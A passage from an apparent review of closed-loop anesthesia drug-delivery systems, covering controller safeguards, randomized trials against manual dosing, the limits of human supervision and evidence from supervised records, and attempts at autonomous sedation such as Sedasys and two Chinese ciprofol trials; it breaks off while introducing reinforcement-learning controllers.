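Equipment failures are much more common than unusual patients. In a case that van Heusden and colleagues call typical, an electric surgical instrument blocked the brain signal 14 minutes into the anesthetic, and the propofol syringe ran out at 27 minutes. They expect some temporary hardware failure in most operations.

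Controllers respond to a lost signal in different ways. *A comparison of propofol-to-BIS post-operative intensive care sedation* (Neckebroek, Ionescu and colleagues, 2018) used a system that stops relying on the BIS when signal quality falls below 50 percent, holds the last drug concentration and sounds an alarm. AsisTIVA gradually raises the propofol target when the signal is poor. Holding the concentration could let a patient wake if the surgeon starts a more painful step, while raising it could lower the blood pressure of a patient who already has enough propofol. Both responses are reasonable for the few minutes it takes to replace an electrode.

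Signal checks catch only readings that look unreliable. AsisTIVA's software treats the BIS as imprecise when forehead muscle activity is too high, so a tense forehead shouldn't trigger a dose like the 19 milligrams a minute in the example. Such checks can miss a falsely high BIS after ketamine, because the signal may be clean.

Other vital signs can supply a further check. Hureau, Caillau and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical efficacy and safety of automatic remifentanil administration*, tested a controller that stops the opioid if systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers) drops below 80 or the heart rate drops below 45. When the pressure is between 80 and 100 and falling, the controller reduces the infusion by the fraction

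(previous pressure − present pressure) / (previous pressure − 80).

If the pressure falls from 95 to 90, the fraction is 5/15, so the software cuts an infusion of 0.15 micrograms per kilogram per minute by a third, to 0.10. No other rule in the software can bypass these two.

The anesthesiologist can also switch to manual control. In Hureau and colleagues' trial, clinicians interrupted automatic delivery 13 times in 9 of 26 patients because the patients were reacting to the surgery and needed an extra dose of remifentanil. The automatic group's results include the benefit of these rescues.

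### How well controllers hold the target

Besides time in target, researchers score a controller by its performance error, the percentage by which the measured value differs from the target. A BIS of 45 with a target of 50 is an error of −10 percent. The median error shows whether the patient tends to be too deep or too light. The median absolute error is the typical size of the error regardless of sign, and "wobble" measures how much the error varies. The global score adds the median absolute error to the wobble and divides the sum by the fraction of time in target, so lower scores are better.

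Schiavo and colleagues used ACTIVA in 139 patients having plastic surgery and compared the results with published figures for two earlier systems. All values are medians.

| | ACTIVA | Dual-Loop | iControl-RP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 139 | 83 | 75 |
| Time with the index at 40 to 60 | 79.4% | 85% | 88.2% |
| Time below 40 | 16.2% | 12% | 7.6% |
| Median error | −10% | −6% | −3.3% |
| Median absolute error | 12% | 10.5% | 7% |
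| Wobble | 8% | 8% | 6.1% |
| Global score | 26.3 | 23 | 14.6 |
| Time to reach an index below 60 | 1.7 min | 4.7 min | 4.1 min |

All three systems kept patients somewhat deeper than the target. ACTIVA put patients to sleep fastest but used the most propofol to do so, 1.9 milligrams per kilogram against 1.1 for Dual-Loop and 1.6 for iControl-RP. The systems are hard to rank from these figures because the patients and operations differed, and iControl-RP used a different index of anesthetic depth, the WAVCNS. The ACTIVA study by Schiavo and colleagues had no manually treated group, so it can't show whether the system did better than an anesthesiologist would have with the same patients.

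### Trials against manual dosing

Randomized trials provide that comparison. One of the largest, by Puri and colleagues (2016), compared manual dosing with an Indian controller called CLADS in 242 patients. The BIS stayed in its target range about 81 percent of the time with CLADS and about 55 percent with manual dosing. *Closed-loop anaesthesia delivery system (CLADS) using bispectral index* (2007) had reported an earlier trial of the same controller in only 40 patients. According to *Robotic Anesthesia*, the controller's formula accounts for the delay in the BIS reading and the delay before a change in the infusion has its full effect.

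The Japanese trial of AsisTIVA randomized 120 adults and found a gap of similar size. The results for each component account for the gap.

| Share of the operation with adequate control | Automatic | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| All three together | 87.2% | 65.2% |
| Muscle relaxation | 90.8% | 72.3% |
| Sedation | 96.4% | 89.9% |
| Pain control | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Sedation and pain control together | 96.1% | 89.9% |

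Most of the advantage was in muscle relaxation, and excluding it shrinks the gap from 22 percentage points to 6. The monitor stimulates a nerve four times and counts the twitches, and the researchers scored relaxation as inadequate whenever the count was not exactly one. A machine can hold the count at one more easily than a busy person can. However, *Anesthesia Management via an Automated Control System for Propofol, Remifentanil, and Rocuronium* calls relaxation less important than the other two components and notes that some operations don't need it to stay constant.

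The trial is less informative about harm. All 60 patients in the manual group had at least one adverse event by 48 hours after surgery, compared with 54 of 60 in the automatic group. The count included every event, whether or not the dosing had caused it, and none of the events was serious. Patients took 9.4 minutes to wake after automatic control and 8.4 minutes after manual control, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only four patients in the trial had severe systemic disease, and the researchers excluded anyone having cardiovascular surgery or a nerve block.

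The trial tested only whether AsisTIVA was no more than 5 percentage points worse than anesthesiologists. The researchers say they did not test whether it was better, partly because some anesthesiologists might worry about losing their jobs.

Two smaller Chinese trials favored closed-loop delivery. Liu, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Closed-Loop Control Better than Open-Loop Control of Profofol TCI Guided by BIS*, randomized 180 patients at three hospitals. All received propofol by target-controlled infusion, with either the software or an anesthesiologist adjusting the target. The software did slightly better. *Clinical evaluation of bispectral index‐guided closed‐loop infusion of propofol for preschool children* compared automatic and manual dosing in 120 children aged 1 to 6. The automatic group spent more time at an adequate depth and less time too lightly anesthetized.

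The size of the advantage depends heavily on the clinicians in the comparison group. In Puri and colleagues' trial, CLADS kept the BIS in range 81 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for clinicians. In the Japanese trial, the figures were 96 percent for AsisTIVA and 88 percent for clinicians. In the Dutch trial of the propofol adviser, clinicians who couldn't see the advice managed 84 percent. The indexes and ranges differed a little, but CLADS did worse than the unaided clinicians in the Japanese and Dutch trials. A hospital whose anesthesiologists already follow the BIS closely should expect to gain less than the headline result.

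#### An opioid controller in burn surgery

In Hureau and colleagues' trial in burn surgery, the software controlled only remifentanil, and anesthetists set the propofol by hand in both groups. The BIS was between 40 and 60 for 37 percent of the time in the automatic group and 43 percent in the manual group. That difference is well within what chance would produce (p = 0.62), so it is not good evidence that automation made sedation worse.

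The figures are therefore more informative about manual dosing. In both groups, the BIS was below 40 for over half the time, even though the anesthetists could see it. The trial's protocol may have contributed. When the BIS was between 25 and 40, anesthetists were supposed to lower the propofol target by 0.5 micrograms per milliliter and wait for the calculated concentration to reach the new target before changing it again. They changed the target a median of four times per patient.

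The software adjusted remifentanil using the Analgesia Nociception Index, which estimates from small variations in heart rate how well the opioid is suppressing the body's reaction to surgery. It made a median of 57 changes per patient, compared with 7 by hand, and patients received 18 percent less of the drug. The index was between 50 and 70 for 46 percent of the time in both groups, so the more frequent changes did not keep it in that range any longer. The groups also started remifentanil differently, before the automatic mode took over, which might explain part of the reduction.

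Hureau and colleagues also report that, among patients who had an episode of abnormal heart rate or blood pressure, those in the automatic group (12 of 26) spent 4.2 percent of the operation in that state, against 19.4 percent for those in the manual group (8 of 26). More than half of the patients in each group had no episode, so the median across all patients would be zero in both groups. Episodes typically lasted one minute in the automatic group and two in the manual group. Pain after surgery was similar in both.

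#### Several controllers at once

In a 2020 trial, Joosten and colleagues tested three independent controllers together: one for anesthesia and pain control, one for fluids and one for ventilation. They randomly assigned 90 noncardiac surgery patients aged 60 or over to manual or automated control. A week later, the median score on a 30-point test of memory and thinking had fallen by one point in the manual group and had not changed in the automated group.

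This trial is unusual because it measured impaired thinking after surgery, which matters to patients in a way that time in target does not. But the one-point difference was small and only narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.033), and the trial can't show which controller was responsible. The automated group spent less time with a BIS below 40, received less excess fluid and had fewer periods of low carbon dioxide, any of which might have helped.

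Blood pressure controllers have produced the more usual result of better control without a clear clinical benefit. *Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found that these controllers kept blood pressure in range longer than manual dosing did. It found no significant difference in adverse events or time in intensive care, possibly because the trials were too small to detect one.

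### The pooled evidence

In April 2026, Felippe and colleagues published a meta-analysis in the *British Journal of Anaesthesia*. It covered 17 randomized trials, with 1,898 patients in total, that compared BIS-guided closed loops with manual dosing. Eichhorn's *Summary of "Closed-loop systems for automated hypnotic drug delivery during general anaesthesia"* (2026) and Medical Dialogues' *Would You Trust a Computer to Deliver Your Anesthesia?* report the main results.

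| | Closed loop compared with manual dosing |
|---|---|
| **Control quality** | |
| Time within 10 points of the BIS target | 17.6 percentage points more |
| Time with BIS below 40 | 17.2 percentage points less |
| Time with BIS above 60 | No difference |
| **Recovery** | |
| Time until removal of the breathing tube | 1.7 minutes shorter |
| **Drug use and possible harm** | |
| Total propofol | No difference |
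| Drugs to raise blood pressure | No difference |

The extra time in target is about 20 minutes in a two-hour operation. This nearly equals the reduction in time below a BIS of 40, so the controllers improved depth control almost entirely by preventing excessively deep anesthesia. Medical Dialogues suggests that clinicians deliberately err on the deep side because they fear awareness more than excessive depth. A controller that treats BIS values of 40 and 60 as equally far from the target does not favor deeper anesthesia.

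Whether patients benefit depends on how harmful the deep periods were. Eichhorn points out that deep anesthesia might contribute to unstable blood pressure during surgery and confusion afterwards, but a shorter time below 40 is still a surrogate endpoint. Closed-loop delivery did not reduce the need for drugs to raise blood pressure. Another review, *Hemodynamic stability of closed loop anesthesia systems*, pooled 20 studies and found modestly better stability. Blood pressure was acceptable 88 percent of the time with closed loops and 85 percent of the time with manual control.

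The gain in recovery time is also small. Removing the breathing tube 1.7 minutes sooner makes little difference to a patient, though it might matter to a hospital that runs many short operations.

Felippe and colleagues conclude that closed loops have a superior safety profile in controlling anesthetic depth. This describes how well the machine avoids a deep BIS and isn't evidence of fewer injuries. The unchanged time with a BIS above 60 also doesn't establish that closed loops add no risk of awareness, although Medical Dialogues interprets it that way. A patient can have a BIS above 60 without being aware, and awareness is too rare for data from 1,898 patients to show whether closed loops make it more or less common.

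An earlier review, *Performance of closed-loop systems for intravenous drug administration*, by Spataru, Eiben and Pluddemann, also gives reason for caution about the averages. It included 32 studies from a search up to November 2022 and rated the certainty of the evidence low or very low for most outcomes. Its estimate for recovery after propofol, 1.3 minutes faster, is close to the newer one.

In 2017, *Closed-Loop Delivery Systems Versus Manually Controlled Administration of Total IV Anesthesia* found that closed loops reduced the median absolute error by 5.8 percentage points on average. But about 90 percent of the variation among trial results came from real differences among the trials rather than chance, so the average is a poor prediction for any one hospital. This much variation is what one would expect if some comparison groups were much better at manual dosing than others.

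### Use outside trials

Hospitals have more routine experience with end-tidal control of inhaled anesthetics than with BIS-guided propofol. GE HealthCare has announced the results of a University of Michigan study of its End-tidal Control software.

The researchers examined 12,818 adult anesthetics given between April 2023 and September 2024 on machines that had the software. Clinicians used it in 6,755 of them, or 52.7 percent. In those cases, median fresh gas flow during maintenance was 62.3 percent lower, and use of the anesthetic sevoflurane was 39.3 percent lower. The reduction in sevoflurane was probably smaller because at a low flow the fresh gas has to carry more anesthetic to replace what the patient absorbs.

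These are savings in money and greenhouse gases. The study was not designed to test whether patients were safer, and GE HealthCare partly funded it. It was also observational, and use of the software depended strongly on the clinician. Clinicians who like low gas flows may be quicker to adopt it and might have used less gas anyway.

In 6,063 cases, the clinician had a closed loop available but controlled the anesthesia manually. Hospitals that want to collect safety data from routine use during staged deployment therefore can't assume that every suitable patient will contribute, and the patients whose clinicians choose automation may differ from the rest.

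BIS-guided systems have taken longer to reach the market. In 2015, Billard described the closed loops for muscle relaxants and sedatives as prototypes without European or American approval. In 2023, the AsisTIVA trial's investigators reported that there was still no system on sale for automating intravenous anesthetics. They were preparing for AsisTIVA's commercial launch in Japan, where the Japanese Society of Anesthesiologists had published guidelines that spring on which institutions and users should be allowed to operate such systems.

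The investigators say that AsisTIVA cannot replace an anesthesiologist. Someone with specialist training must watch it continuously and respond quickly if a monitor or infusion line fails. By contrast, *Enhanced SynPID by Tracking Varying Targets Applied to General Anaesthesia* lists among the benefits of closed loops that a single anesthetist could supervise several operations from a control room. The AsisTIVA results don't support that arrangement, because an anesthesiologist continually monitored every patient in the automatic group.

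## Human supervision as a safeguard and as a source of misleading evidence

In the closed-loop trials, an anesthesiologist could take over from the machine at any time. People have concluded from such trials both that a supervising anesthesiologist makes closed-loop delivery safe and that a system with a good record under supervision would also be safe without supervision.

The better supervision works, the less evidence a good safety record provides about the controller itself. If supervisors caught every dangerous dose in time, no patient would be injured, whether the controller gave such a dose once a year or once a day.

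### The four parts of a rescue

If the needle slips out of our patient's vein while a closed loop is giving propofol, the anesthesiologist has to notice that something is wrong, work out that the drug isn't reaching the blood, decide to overrule the controller, and restore the anesthetic before the patient wakes. Someone who succeeded at each step 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, would complete only about 81 percent of rescues (0.95⁴).

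*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), written by a psychologist who studied industrial plants, gives the classic argument that automation makes the supervisor's job harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who must watch for failures and take over when one occurs. But operators maintain the skill and knowledge they need by running the process themselves, which the machine now does. A takeover also demands more skill than ordinary operation, because something has usually already gone wrong.

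The most direct test in anesthesia would be to have anesthesiologists in a simulator supervise a closed-loop system that fails without warning. Such experiments appear to be very rare. Most of the evidence comes from aviation, industry and anesthesia studies of related problems.

#### Noticing

Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. She concludes that an alarm has to detect rare faults, which leaves the problem of who will notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve this problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

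Half an hour may be too pessimistic for an operating room, where an anesthesiologist has more to do than watch one display. *Comparison of the Effects of Automated and Manual Record Keeping* describes older research that measured how quickly anesthetists spotted abnormal values on a patient monitor. Their vigilance was no worse when a machine or an assistant kept the records. However, a record-keeping machine makes no dosing decisions, so the result doesn't show how well anesthetists watch a controller they have come to trust.

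That trust can lead to complacency, which the FDA defines as monitoring a technology less regularly or less vigilantly because one suspects fewer errors. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, complacency affects experts as well as novices and is more likely with highly reliable systems. In one experiment cited there, people caught more of the automation's failures when it was less reliable, but even then they did worse than people doing the task by hand. Operators tend to overtrust systems that fail only once in 10 million hours, according to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*.

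An improved controller could therefore injure more patients. Suppose a controller makes 20 dangerous errors in 1,000 operations and its wary supervisors miss 5 percent of them, so one patient is injured on average. An upgrade cuts the errors to 5, but the supervisors relax and miss 30 percent. Expected injuries rise from 1 to 1.5.

*A human in the loop in surgery automation* (Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) argues that surgeons will do less and oversee more as robots gain autonomy. If the complacency research applies to surgeons and anesthesiologists, they will pay less attention to this oversight as they become responsible for more of it.

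A closed loop can also hide a problem from the anesthesiologist. If a controller uses a drug to maintain a bleeding patient's blood pressure, the low-pressure alarm stays silent until the drug can no longer compensate. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure in this way. The FDA raises the same concern about closed-loop devices and recommends that they show how much drug they are giving and have given, with alarms where necessary. An alarm on the infusion rate could warn the anesthesiologist while the patient's blood pressure is still normal.

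#### Diagnosing

Finding the cause of a problem is difficult even without automation. In *Anesthesiologists' management of simulated critical incidents*, an older simulator study with no closed loop, only 40 percent of participants correctly diagnosed a severe allergic reaction. Sixty-three percent made fixation errors, meaning they kept to a plan despite signs that contradicted it. Participants who gathered more information during the allergic reaction diagnosed it correctly more often and made fewer treatment errors.

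A supervisor may have less of that information. Bainbridge describes plant operators who arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing. An anesthesiologist who has stayed in the room knows a great deal about the patient, but might not know that the controller has doubled the propofol rate in the last ten minutes.

#### Deciding and acting in time

Hospitals would buy a controller because it holds a target better than people do, and then ask a person to judge when it is wrong. Bainbridge argues that people cannot check such decisions one by one and can judge only whether they look acceptable overall. An anesthesiologist cannot verify a new propofol rate every 5 seconds, but can see that a calculated propofol concentration of 6 µg/mL makes no sense for a frail patient who was deeply asleep at 2 µg/mL.

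How long a clinician has to intervene depends on the fault. Bainbridge would rely only on an automatic response for failures that develop within seconds. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she would not build the plant. Most propofol errors during general anesthesia leave more time, because the drug acts with a delay and a ventilator is already supporting the patient's breathing. Clinicians have less time when a patient is sedated without a breathing tube.

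Clinicians with rusty skills lose some of that time. Experienced operators move a process to a new level with few actions, while beginners make it swing around the target. Bainbridge warns that an expert who has only been monitoring may perform like a beginner. With propofol, that could mean giving a second dose before the first has taken effect.

### Skill loss after exposure to AI

Skill loss is hard to study because researchers need to observe clinicians working without the machine both before and after they get used to it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) made these observations at four Polish centers in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Near the end of 2021, the centers introduced software that marks suspected polyps on the screen during colonoscopy, and from then on they used it on some days but not others.

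The study compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 unassisted examinations from the three months after. It excluded the first 100 examinations at each center after the software arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. Without the software's help, it fell by 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age, sex and symptoms.

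But something else changed besides the software. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening program on January 1, 2022, which let the centers take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier and the patients may have differed in ways the adjustment missed. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which might have shown whether they were rushing.

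With AI assistance, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations. This is also below the 28.4 percent they found before the software was introduced, although the difference could be due to chance. A change in patients or workload could explain why both the assisted and unassisted rates were lower. Budzyń and colleagues offer another explanation, that the doctors' unassisted performance had declined. They suggest that earlier randomized trials may have overstated the benefit of such software by comparing it with doctors whose performance it had already worsened.

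Three months is a short time to lose a skill that the doctors had built up over an average of 27.6 years. The researchers suspect that the doctors had become less motivated, focused and responsible when working without AI, which would mean they had lost attention more than ability. One of the researchers, Yuichi Mori, told Scientific American that more studies are needed to confirm the effect and that it has no established solution.

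The problem could be worse in anesthesia. The Polish doctors still performed the whole examination when the software was on, whereas a closed loop takes over the dosing completely. However, anesthesiologists can keep in practice by dosing some patients manually. Bainbridge proposed a short period of manual control in each shift, or simulator practice where that is impractical. She also worried that later generations would never acquire the skills that the first supervisors of automated plants relied on, which came from years of manual work. Trainee anesthesiologists who began with closed loops could lack manual dosing skills for the same reason.

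### The case for supervision

In 2022, while the FDA was drafting its guidance on closed-loop devices, the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) told the agency that the operating room would be a particularly safe environment for such devices because an anesthesia provider is continuously present. It is surely a safer environment for them than an ordinary hospital ward.

A supervisor who stays in the room can respond without the delay of coming from another room, but may still fail to notice or understand a fault. The society also suggested classifying devices by the robustness of their sensors and the observability of the system, both of which would affect how well a person could supervise them.

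Supporters add that automation frees clinicians' attention. *Prediction of surgery start for automated anesthesia using draping detection* describes anesthesiologists switching among procedures, drugs, records and teaching, which may lead to errors. Hureau and colleagues cite an editorial by Kuck and Johnson, who want automation to reduce workload so that anesthetists can concentrate on more important tasks. Cannesson and Rinehart (2013), in *Closed-loop systems and automation in the era of patients safety*, compare closed loops to an airliner's autopilot, which leaves the pilot in charge of the flight. Both researchers hold equity in a company that develops closed-loop devices.

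In a randomized trial by Dussaussoy and colleagues, automatic dosing of propofol and remifentanil reduced the anesthesiologist's workload during vascular or chest surgery. A lighter workload helps the patient if the anesthesiologist uses the spare attention to look at the surgical field or plan for blood loss. It could also leave the anesthesiologist bored, which would increase the risk of complacency.

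Some evidence suggests that clinicians can do better with a working controller than alone. In *Evaluation of a novel closed-loop fluid-administration system*, 20 anesthesiologists managed simulated bleeding. When the closed loop was giving fluid, treatment began earlier and the simulated heart pumped more blood than when the clinicians worked alone. Senior anesthesiologists did not do significantly better than trainees. The controller was working properly, though, and bleeding was the problem it was built to treat.

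Cannesson and Rinehart also criticized Sedasys, a propofol sedation machine intended for gastroenterologists, for replacing the people best trained to rescue a patient. How well supervision protects a patient therefore depends on the supervisor's ability to manage the drug's effects, including blocked airways and low blood pressure.

If a manufacturer instructs users to recognize an emerging danger and intervene, the FDA wants it to provide test results showing that this adequately controls the risk. The agency also wants designers to consider how long users take to react.

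Supervised trials have generally found good control without an increase in serious harm, so it is reasonable to believe that a well-trained anesthesiologist in the room makes closed-loop delivery safer than it would be without supervision. The size of this benefit is unknown because the trials seldom tested how well supervisors handled dangerous failures.

### From a supervised record to unsupervised use

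Suppose that a propofol controller completes 1,000 supervised operations with 20 rescues and no injuries. A hospital wants to know how many patients it would have injured if nobody had been there. The answer depends on how many of the rescues were necessary, meaning that the patient would otherwise have been injured. It also depends on corrections that nobody recorded as rescues. The expected number of injuries is

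R × p + U × q,

where R is the number of recorded rescues and p is the share that prevented an injury, while U and q are the same quantities for unrecorded corrections.

| Share of the 20 rescues that were necessary | Injuries per 1,000 if unrecorded corrections prevented none | Injuries per 1,000 if unrecorded corrections prevented 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 |
| 10% | 2 | 12 |
| 50% | 10 | 20 |
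| All | 20 | 30 |

The same record is therefore consistent with a controller that would injure nobody and with one that would injure 30 patients in every 1,000. (Chance adds more uncertainty, since even 1,000 unsupervised operations without an injury could not rule out a rate of a few per thousand.)

It is difficult to tell whether a rescue was necessary. After clinicians in Hureau and colleagues' burn surgery trial interrupted the controller to give extra opioid, nobody could find out whether the controller would have caught up by itself a minute later or the patients would have kept reacting to the surgery until their blood pressure became dangerous.

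The number of rescues also depends on the supervisor. A cautious anesthesiologist might step in when the BIS reaches 62, while a colleague waits until 70. If a second hospital used the same controller for 1,000 operations and recorded only 5 rescues, it might have had easier patients or staff who were slower to step in. Growing complacency would also lower the rescue rate, at least until a patient was hurt, so a falling rate doesn't necessarily mean progress.

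Many useful corrections never count as rescues. An anesthesiologist might press a loose electrode back into place, give some opioid just before the surgeon cuts, or switch to manual control before injecting ketamine. The controller then continues without trouble, and its record looks better than it would have without help.

This help is part of some systems' design. McSleepy, an experimental system described in *Robotic Anesthesia*, pauses between giving propofol and giving the muscle relaxant. If the anesthesiologist has difficulty ventilating the patient through a mask, they can press a button to stop the system from giving the relaxant. This could prevent a situation in which a paralyzed patient can't breathe and nobody can get a tube in. A log might record the button press as routine input, but a machine working alone would need another way to detect that mask ventilation was failing.

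Clinicians also choose which patients get the controller. If they dose the frailest patients by hand, the 1,000 operations include too few of the cases where the controller is most likely to fail. If a clinician switches to manual control 20 minutes into a three-hour operation and does not switch back, the operation provides only 20 minutes of evidence about the controller, even though the hospital counts it as a full case without injury.

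### Recovering the missing evidence

Better logs are the easiest improvement. The FDA recommends that manufacturers consider recording system variables, mode changes, the number of clinician interventions and every input to the device. A hospital could then find all the overrides, including those the staff had forgotten. But the log would not show that someone pressed an electrode back into place or that the surgeon agreed to pause. It also would not show why a clinician overrode the system unless the clinician entered a reason, and a busy clinician may tap the first one on the list.

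Independent anesthesiologists could review each rescue to judge whether it was necessary. They should see the record only up to the moment of the rescue, because knowing about a good outcome can make the danger look smaller than it was. Mixing in stretches of the same operations without a recorded rescue would show how often reviewers see danger where none developed, and might also reveal early corrections that nobody logged.

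Reviewers still have to guess what would have happened had no one intervened. If one considered 4 of the 20 rescues necessary and another considered 14, the estimate from the recorded rescues would range from 4 to 14 injuries per 1,000 operations. Averaging the two would hide the disagreement. Reviewers also can't see anything the monitors missed, such as blood collecting under the drapes.

Simulation can estimate what would have happened if no one had overridden the controller. Engineers would fit a model of the patient to the data recorded before the override, then simulate the rest of the operation with the controller still running. Because those data would fit many slightly different simulated patients, engineers could repeat the run with thousands of them. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, which the FDA describes, the real device responds to a computer model of the patient, so the test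 includes the device's actual pump and delays. If the simulated BIS returned to target in nearly every run, the override was probably unnecessary.

The result would be only as good as the model. A model fitted to propofol and BIS data does not include a slipped needle or a bleeding artery unless an engineer adds it, and Bainbridge points out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault. The model also cannot reliably predict whether ten minutes at a BIS of 75 would have left a particular patient with a memory of the operation.

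Delayed-takeover tests would measure how long a patient can safely wait for help after the controller fails. Researchers would let the controller fail in a full-scale simulator and keep the anesthesiologist out of the room for one, three or ten minutes. If teams saved every simulated patient after one minute but only half after ten, a hospital would know that it could not rely on a clinician ten minutes away as a fallback for that fault. Repeating the test with the clinician in the room but busy with another task would show how long it takes to notice the fault, separately from the time needed to reach the room.

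Participants in a simulator study would probably expect something to go wrong, so they would watch more closely than someone supervising their two-hundredth uneventful operation. The FDA cautions that errors in using automation may not be predictable until people use the device in realistic conditions, and suggests that some testing may have to happen during actual care. But researchers can't delay a rescue during actual care if the delay would endanger the patient. The simulator also can't show how often the fault will occur in real operations, which the hospital would need to know to estimate the expected number of injuries from the results.

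## Autonomous delivery: how close systems have come and what removing the clinician changes

Researchers and manufacturers have called several systems autonomous, but none of the best-known ones has a published record of working without a clinician ready to take over.

| System | What it adjusts | Who could intervene | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sedasys | Propofol during endoscopy | Endoscopist and nurse in the room, with an anesthesia professional immediately available | Supervised closed-loop delivery |
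| McSleepy | A sedative, an opioid and a muscle relaxant | Anesthesiologist | Supervised closed-loop delivery |
| Two Chinese controllers | Ciprofol, a drug related to propofol | Not stated in the trial registrations | Unclear |
| O2matic PRO100 | Oxygen flow for hospital patients who are breathing for themselves | Nurses and respiratory therapists, with a separate monitor to alert them | Supervised closed-loop delivery, with looser supervision |

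A machine can do without an anesthesiologist and still depend on a nurse who knows how to open a blocked airway.

### Sedasys

Sedasys came closest to removing the anesthesiologist from propofol sedation. Ethicon Endo-Surgery, a Johnson & Johnson company, designed it to let a gastroenterologist and a nurse give propofol for colonoscopies and stomach examinations.

The clinician chose an infusion rate, and the machine calculated a loading dose and then ran the infusion. It monitored blood oxygen, exhaled carbon dioxide, heart rate and blood pressure. It tested whether the patient was responsive by using an earpiece and a vibrating handset to prompt a squeeze. If the patient stopped squeezing, the machine blocked any increase in the dose. If breathing faltered or the oxygen level fell, it reduced or stopped the propofol.

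Only the clinician could raise the infusion rate on Sedasys. This one-way design is much safer than a full closed loop, because a false reading could interrupt the sedation but couldn't make the machine give more drug. Sedasys therefore automated less of the dosing than propofol controllers that raise and lower the rate automatically.

In the pivotal trial, *Computer-assisted personalized sedation for upper endoscopy and colonoscopy* (2011), Pambianco and colleagues randomized 1,000 adults to Sedasys or usual sedation with an opioid and a benzodiazepine. The main outcome combined how far blood oxygen fell below a threshold with how long it stayed there, so 10 seconds at 3 points below would count as 30. The average was 23.6 with Sedasys and 88.0 with usual sedation. Adverse events occurred in 5.8 percent of patients given Sedasys and 8.7 percent of those given usual sedation.

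But the two groups received different drugs as well as different methods of delivery. The trial supports the combination of drug and machine over the sedation that endoscopy teams were then using. It can't show whether the machine was safer than an anesthesiologist giving propofol by hand.

An FDA advisory panel voted 8 to 2 in 2009 to approve Sedasys, but the agency refused approval in 2010. The dispute was largely about who would use the machine. Propofol's label restricts the drug to staff trained in general anesthesia, and Sedasys was meant for staff without that training. Johnson & Johnson appealed, and in 2013 the FDA approved the device only for minimal to moderate sedation during colonoscopy or upper endoscopy, in adults who were healthy or had mild disease. An anesthesia professional had to be immediately available to help.

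Johnson & Johnson stopped selling Sedasys in 2016 after poor sales, during wider cost-cutting in its device business. This was a commercial decision and is not evidence that the machine hurt people, but its safety limits did weaken the business case. Clinics bought Sedasys mainly to save the cost of an anesthesia provider, yet they still needed one close by. They could use the machine only on their healthiest patients, and only for lighter sedation than many endoscopists had come to prefer. Weak sales also kept the record of routine use too small to show how often the machine would fail in a million patients.

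### McSleepy and other research systems

McSleepy gives a sedative, an opioid and a muscle relaxant from the start of the anesthetic until the patient wakes, and adjusts each using a separate measurement. A review by Zaouter and colleagues, including McSleepy's developer Thomas Hemmerling, reports that in a randomized trial of 186 patients, the system controlled unconsciousness and pain better than clinicians did. An anesthesiologist still has to manage the airway.

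The same review describes a "hybrid" system for sedation that reads the BIS every 5 seconds, along with breathing rate and blood oxygen. Patients had fewer episodes of low oxygen than with manual dosing. When breathing or circulation deteriorates, decision-support software helps the anesthesiologist recognize and treat the problem, so the system is designed for use with an anesthesiologist present. In an earlier trial by Leslie and colleagues, a closed loop kept 16 colonoscopy patients at their sedation target 75 percent of the time, and none stopped breathing. However, clinicians had first raised the dose by hand to reach that target.

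### The ciprofol trials

Two trials registered in China in 2025 appear to go further, testing software that doses ciprofol. *Sedation in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy*, a narrative review, describes a pooled analysis of seven trials in which ciprofol caused less respiratory depression and hypoxia than propofol. If ciprofol does have a wider safety margin, it's a sensible drug for a first attempt, but a good result would not apply to the same software giving propofol.

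The endoscopy trial, NCT06857344, planned to enroll 164 adults at five hospitals, according to the copy of the registration published by Syfrah (2025). The software controls the drug in one group and experienced anesthesiologists control it in the other. The main outcome is whether blood oxygen falls below 92 percent at any time. Researchers expected to finish in October 2025, but the registration was last updated that August and still lists the trial as recruiting, with no results.

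The surgical abortion trial, NCT07132151, planned to enroll 167 women at eight hospitals. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Reinforcement Learned Automated Anesthesia Systems During Painless Abortion (AAS-PA)* names a company, Shenzhen United Scheme Technology, as the sponsor. The software adjusts the ciprofol according to vital signs and depth of sedation. The registration copied by Syfrah (2025) lists the trial as not yet recruiting and without results as of August 2025.

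Neither registration states who supervises the software. According to Rokach, the anesthesiologist in the abortion trial takes no part in dosing decisions. The anesthesiologist may still be standing by to ventilate the patient, as ordinary research ethics would require in a first trial. It would therefore be premature to call either system autonomous.

The missing information matters more because the trial's outcome was oxygen saturation below 92 percent. If a patient stops breathing and a nurse lifts the jaw before saturation falls that low, the trial records no event, and the nurse's work is credited to the software. A useful report would count every jaw lift, infusion pause and dose that staff gave by hand.

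The registrations also show signs of haste. The endoscopy trial's hypothesis is that professionals are not inferior to the AI model, but a safety trial needs to show that the model is not inferior to professionals. The abortion trial lists "duration of colonoscopy" among its outcomes, presumably copied from the endoscopy trial. These may be clerical errors, and the full protocols could be better.

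### How a reinforcement-learning controller gets its policy

In a conventional controller, an engineer chooses the formula that turns a BIS reading into a dose. With reinforcement learning, the engineer chooses a reward, a score for how well things are going, and the software searches for a policy that earns as much of it as possible. A policy is a rule that assigns a dose to each state of the patient. The software tries to maximize the return

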